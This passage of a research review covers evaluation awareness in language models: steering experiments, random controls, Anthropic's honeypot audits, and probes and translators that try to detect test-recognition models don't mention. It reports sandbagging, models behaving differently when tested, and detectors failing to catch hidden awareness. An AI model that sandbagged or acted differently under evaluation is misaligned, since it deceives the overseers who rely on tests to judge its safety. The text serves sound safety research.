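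This may be partly because two random directions in a space of n dimensions are almost at right angles, with an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πn)). In QwQ-32B, which has 5,120 dimensions, the average is 0.011, so a random direction pushes very little along any particular direction the model uses. The difference between two real sentences is more likely to lie along directions the model uses, including some that affect its choices. A direction from a single pair also contains every accidental difference between those two sentences.

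The result may depend on the model and the scenario. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers and changed its behaviour on three tasks. Random directions of the same size reproduced none of the effects, but the GLM-5 result suggests that random directions are the weaker control.

A control can also test a rival explanation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) examined whether models act badly in tests because they are scheming or trying to give researchers what they seem to want. In GPT-OSS-20b, steering with sparse-autoencoder features for sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features for scheming. Using only the scheming features, a researcher could have reported that the effect was specific to scheming.

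The Institute's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between behaviour in tests and in use, but wants more evidence before anyone relies on them. The team also tried changing what the model thinks a test is for, rather than whether it recognises one. In early results this worked at least as well, which fits Zhuang and Aranguri's finding that the two kinds of awareness go with different refusal rates.

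### Does awareness cause underperformance?

Some researchers worry that a model will recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly, which is known as sandbagging. An awareness direction might help prevent this, but only if awareness causes the deliberate underperformance. An independent researcher tested this in 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a prompt that made the model underperform.

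The researcher built directions at several layers from prompts that varied the format and the wording about tests separately. At layer 24, the direction separated test prompts from other prompts with an AUROC of about 0.99 when the wording was familiar. With new wording, this fell to 0.64, no better than simple controls such as prompt length. At layer 12, the AUROC on new wording was 0.90, so they chose that layer, before looking at any steering results.

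The researcher also set the criteria for passing in advance. Steering from one extreme to the other had to change accuracy on 300 multiple-choice questions as expected, by at least 5 percentage points and by more than steering along 24 random directions of the same length. The actual change was 1.8 points, and about one in five random directions changed accuracy at least as much.

Layer 24 gave a much larger change of 11.3 points, but the change had the wrong sign, and random directions had effects just as large. Someone who had chosen the layer by its AUROC on familiar prompts and reported only the size of the change would have claimed that awareness strongly affects sandbagging.

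The negative result at layer 12 is weak evidence because the steering was very gentle. On harmless prompts, the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered model was only about 0.001. A prompt also caused the model's underperformance, and a model that underperformed because it recognised a test might respond differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found clear effects in the same model, but it steered three layers at once and used different tasks.

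The study also shows that measuring behaviour can be difficult. The researcher tried two methods of identifying the questions the model was deliberately getting wrong. One counted a question if the model answered it correctly under honest instructions and wrongly under the sandbagging prompt. The other made small random changes to the weights and looked for wrong answers that became correct. The methods agreed on 82 of 153 questions, or 54%. Accuracy over all the questions was still a usable measure, but the study had no reliable label for each question.

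Suppressing awareness also doesn't always change behaviour in the same direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered three open reasoning models towards and away from awareness, and found that the size and direction of the change in behaviour depended on the model and the task. An evaluator therefore can't assume that reducing awareness will increase harmful behaviour, or treat such an increase as proof that the awareness is gone.

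### How Anthropic used such tests

Anthropic has used steering to suppress evaluation awareness in tests described in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) was the company's first to include tests based on the model's internals. Anthropic suppressed awareness both in honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer automated audits.

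The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how they found features that became much more prominent during alignment training, many of them connected with evaluation, and steered against some of them. They took other steering directions from pairs of sentences, such as one saying that the scenario is fiction and one saying that it is real. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that both kinds of steering made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often.

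Choosing features by how much they grew during training has one advantage over choosing them by their effect on mentions, which is that the choice doesn't depend on the score later used to measure success. But alignment training is also supposed to make a model behave better, so a feature that grew during it may contribute directly to good behaviour. Suppressing that feature could then cause misbehaviour even if the model's awareness of the test did not matter.

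Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 with several directions and compared them with random ones. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reproduces the main finding from the system card. One direction, built from the contrast between testing and conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced mentions of tests. The other directions and the random controls had much smaller effects on both. When steered with the testing direction, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less often than Sonnet 4.5.

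The random controls make it unlikely that general disturbance caused the increase. They don't rule out an effect like the one in QwQ-32B, where the same neurons influence both awareness and refusal. The bookshelf result suggests that directions from unrelated sentences would have been a harder test.

Anthropic also singled out the direction with the largest effect. This is prudent if a developer wants to know the worst plausible behaviour when the model doesn't recognise a test. But it probably overestimates the effect of awareness, for the same reason that the best of 500 ablations looks better than it is. The comparison with the earlier models is also uneven, because Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 but used unsteered figures for the others, which might also have misbehaved more if steered.

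The choice of sentences may not carry over to other developers' models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried nine contrasts on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi-K2.5. Four came from Anthropic's reports, and of these only the contrast between fiction and reality worked. That contrast also changed how harmfully the model behaved, so the two effects were hard to separate.

In the same study, steering along a direction derived from a new contrast raised or lowered awareness, depending on the sign, and reduced harm at every strength. The study's interpretation is that the direction represents talk about tests rather than harmfulness. But if harm falls whether awareness rises or falls, the change in awareness can't explain both reductions. Steering along unrelated directions at equal strength would help show whether steering itself made the model less harmful.

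### Detecting awareness that goes unmentioned

To know whether an edit has removed awareness or only mentions of it, researchers need a detector for awareness that the model doesn't express. Montoya and colleagues had some success with probes trained on test and deployment contexts unrelated to programming. They applied the probes to the type-hint models' programming tasks after removing the mentions. On the models' responses, the AUROC was 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5.

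*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separated directions that represent the situation from directions that represent how the model will respond to it. In a model trained to act differently in tests, steering along a situation direction increased test-like behaviour without a matching increase in how often the model mentioned being tested. This is reasonable evidence that a model can respond to a test without mentioning it.

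Anthropic researchers have also trained a system that translates activations into ordinary text. During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model seemed to recognise a test but didn't say so. The translations can suggest where to look, but another model produces them, so they need checking against the audited model's behaviour.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to build a harder and more general test for such detectors. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that print the sign "§" in their answers when they recognise an evaluation. They then trained the model to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning but to keep printing the sign. Unlike the type-hint model, this model has to infer from the content of each prompt that it is being tested. The presence or absence of the sign labels each reply.

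The table shows how often the model printed the sign when its instructions said it belonged to the fictional family, with and without a statement that the interaction was an evaluation.

| Prompts | No statement | Told it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment (simulated office tasks) | 0.2% | 0.4% |
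| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The model clearly recognises exam questions, and on harmful requests the sign that it has recognised a test appears much more often when it is told about the test. But in the simulated office tasks the sign almost never appeared, even when the model was explicitly told in its instructions that it was being evaluated. The absence of the sign is therefore weak evidence that the model has not recognised a test, at least in long tasks.

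Donnelly and colleagues then tested ten linear probes, 22 readings from a method that translates activations into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. They built all of them on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. None consistently beat chance at predicting which replies would contain the sign.

Labelling errors could explain some of this failure. If the model recognises a test but doesn't print the sign, a correct detector will look wrong. Still, many of the cues were as obvious as a multiple-choice question, so the result is discouraging. It doesn't contradict Montoya and colleagues, whose probes distinguished test contexts from deployment contexts. That task is easier because a detector can do it using the content of the prompt, whether or not the model has drawn any conclusion from it.

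*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also shows the difference between reading a prompt and knowing what it means. When researchers rewrote test prompts to disguise them, a model asked to identify them did worse than chance, but a probe on its activations still identified them with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

### A behavioural test for the chatbot

Unlike most evaluators, the engineers have a chatbot with real customers, so they can compare its replies to test complaints with its replies to similar complaints from customers. People who don't know which replies came from tests can label each one as rude or not. If 8% of replies are rude in the tests and 20% in ordinary use, the chatbot treats tests differently, whether or not it mentions being tested.

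They should then count outcomes that don't depend on anyone's view of manners, such as how often the chatbot grants refunds that the company's policy allows and how often it grants refunds that the policy forbids. The neuron they ablated may help the chatbot resist pressure from customers as well as belittle them, just as the neurons in QwQ-32B affected both awareness and refusal. A chatbot that became civil by agreeing to everything would be rated much less rude, but it would cost the company a lot of money in forbidden refunds.

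For controls, the engineers can ablate 19 other neurons, one at a time, from the same layer and with similar typical activity. They should run the same new complaints through each version and have the same people label the replies. If the chosen ablation lowers the rate of rude replies from 20.5% to 7.9% and the controls all stay between 18% and 22%, the choice of neuron mattered. If several controls also lower the rate to about 10%, the drop probably comes from disturbing that layer, and the engineers should check carefully what else the chatbot has stopped doing.
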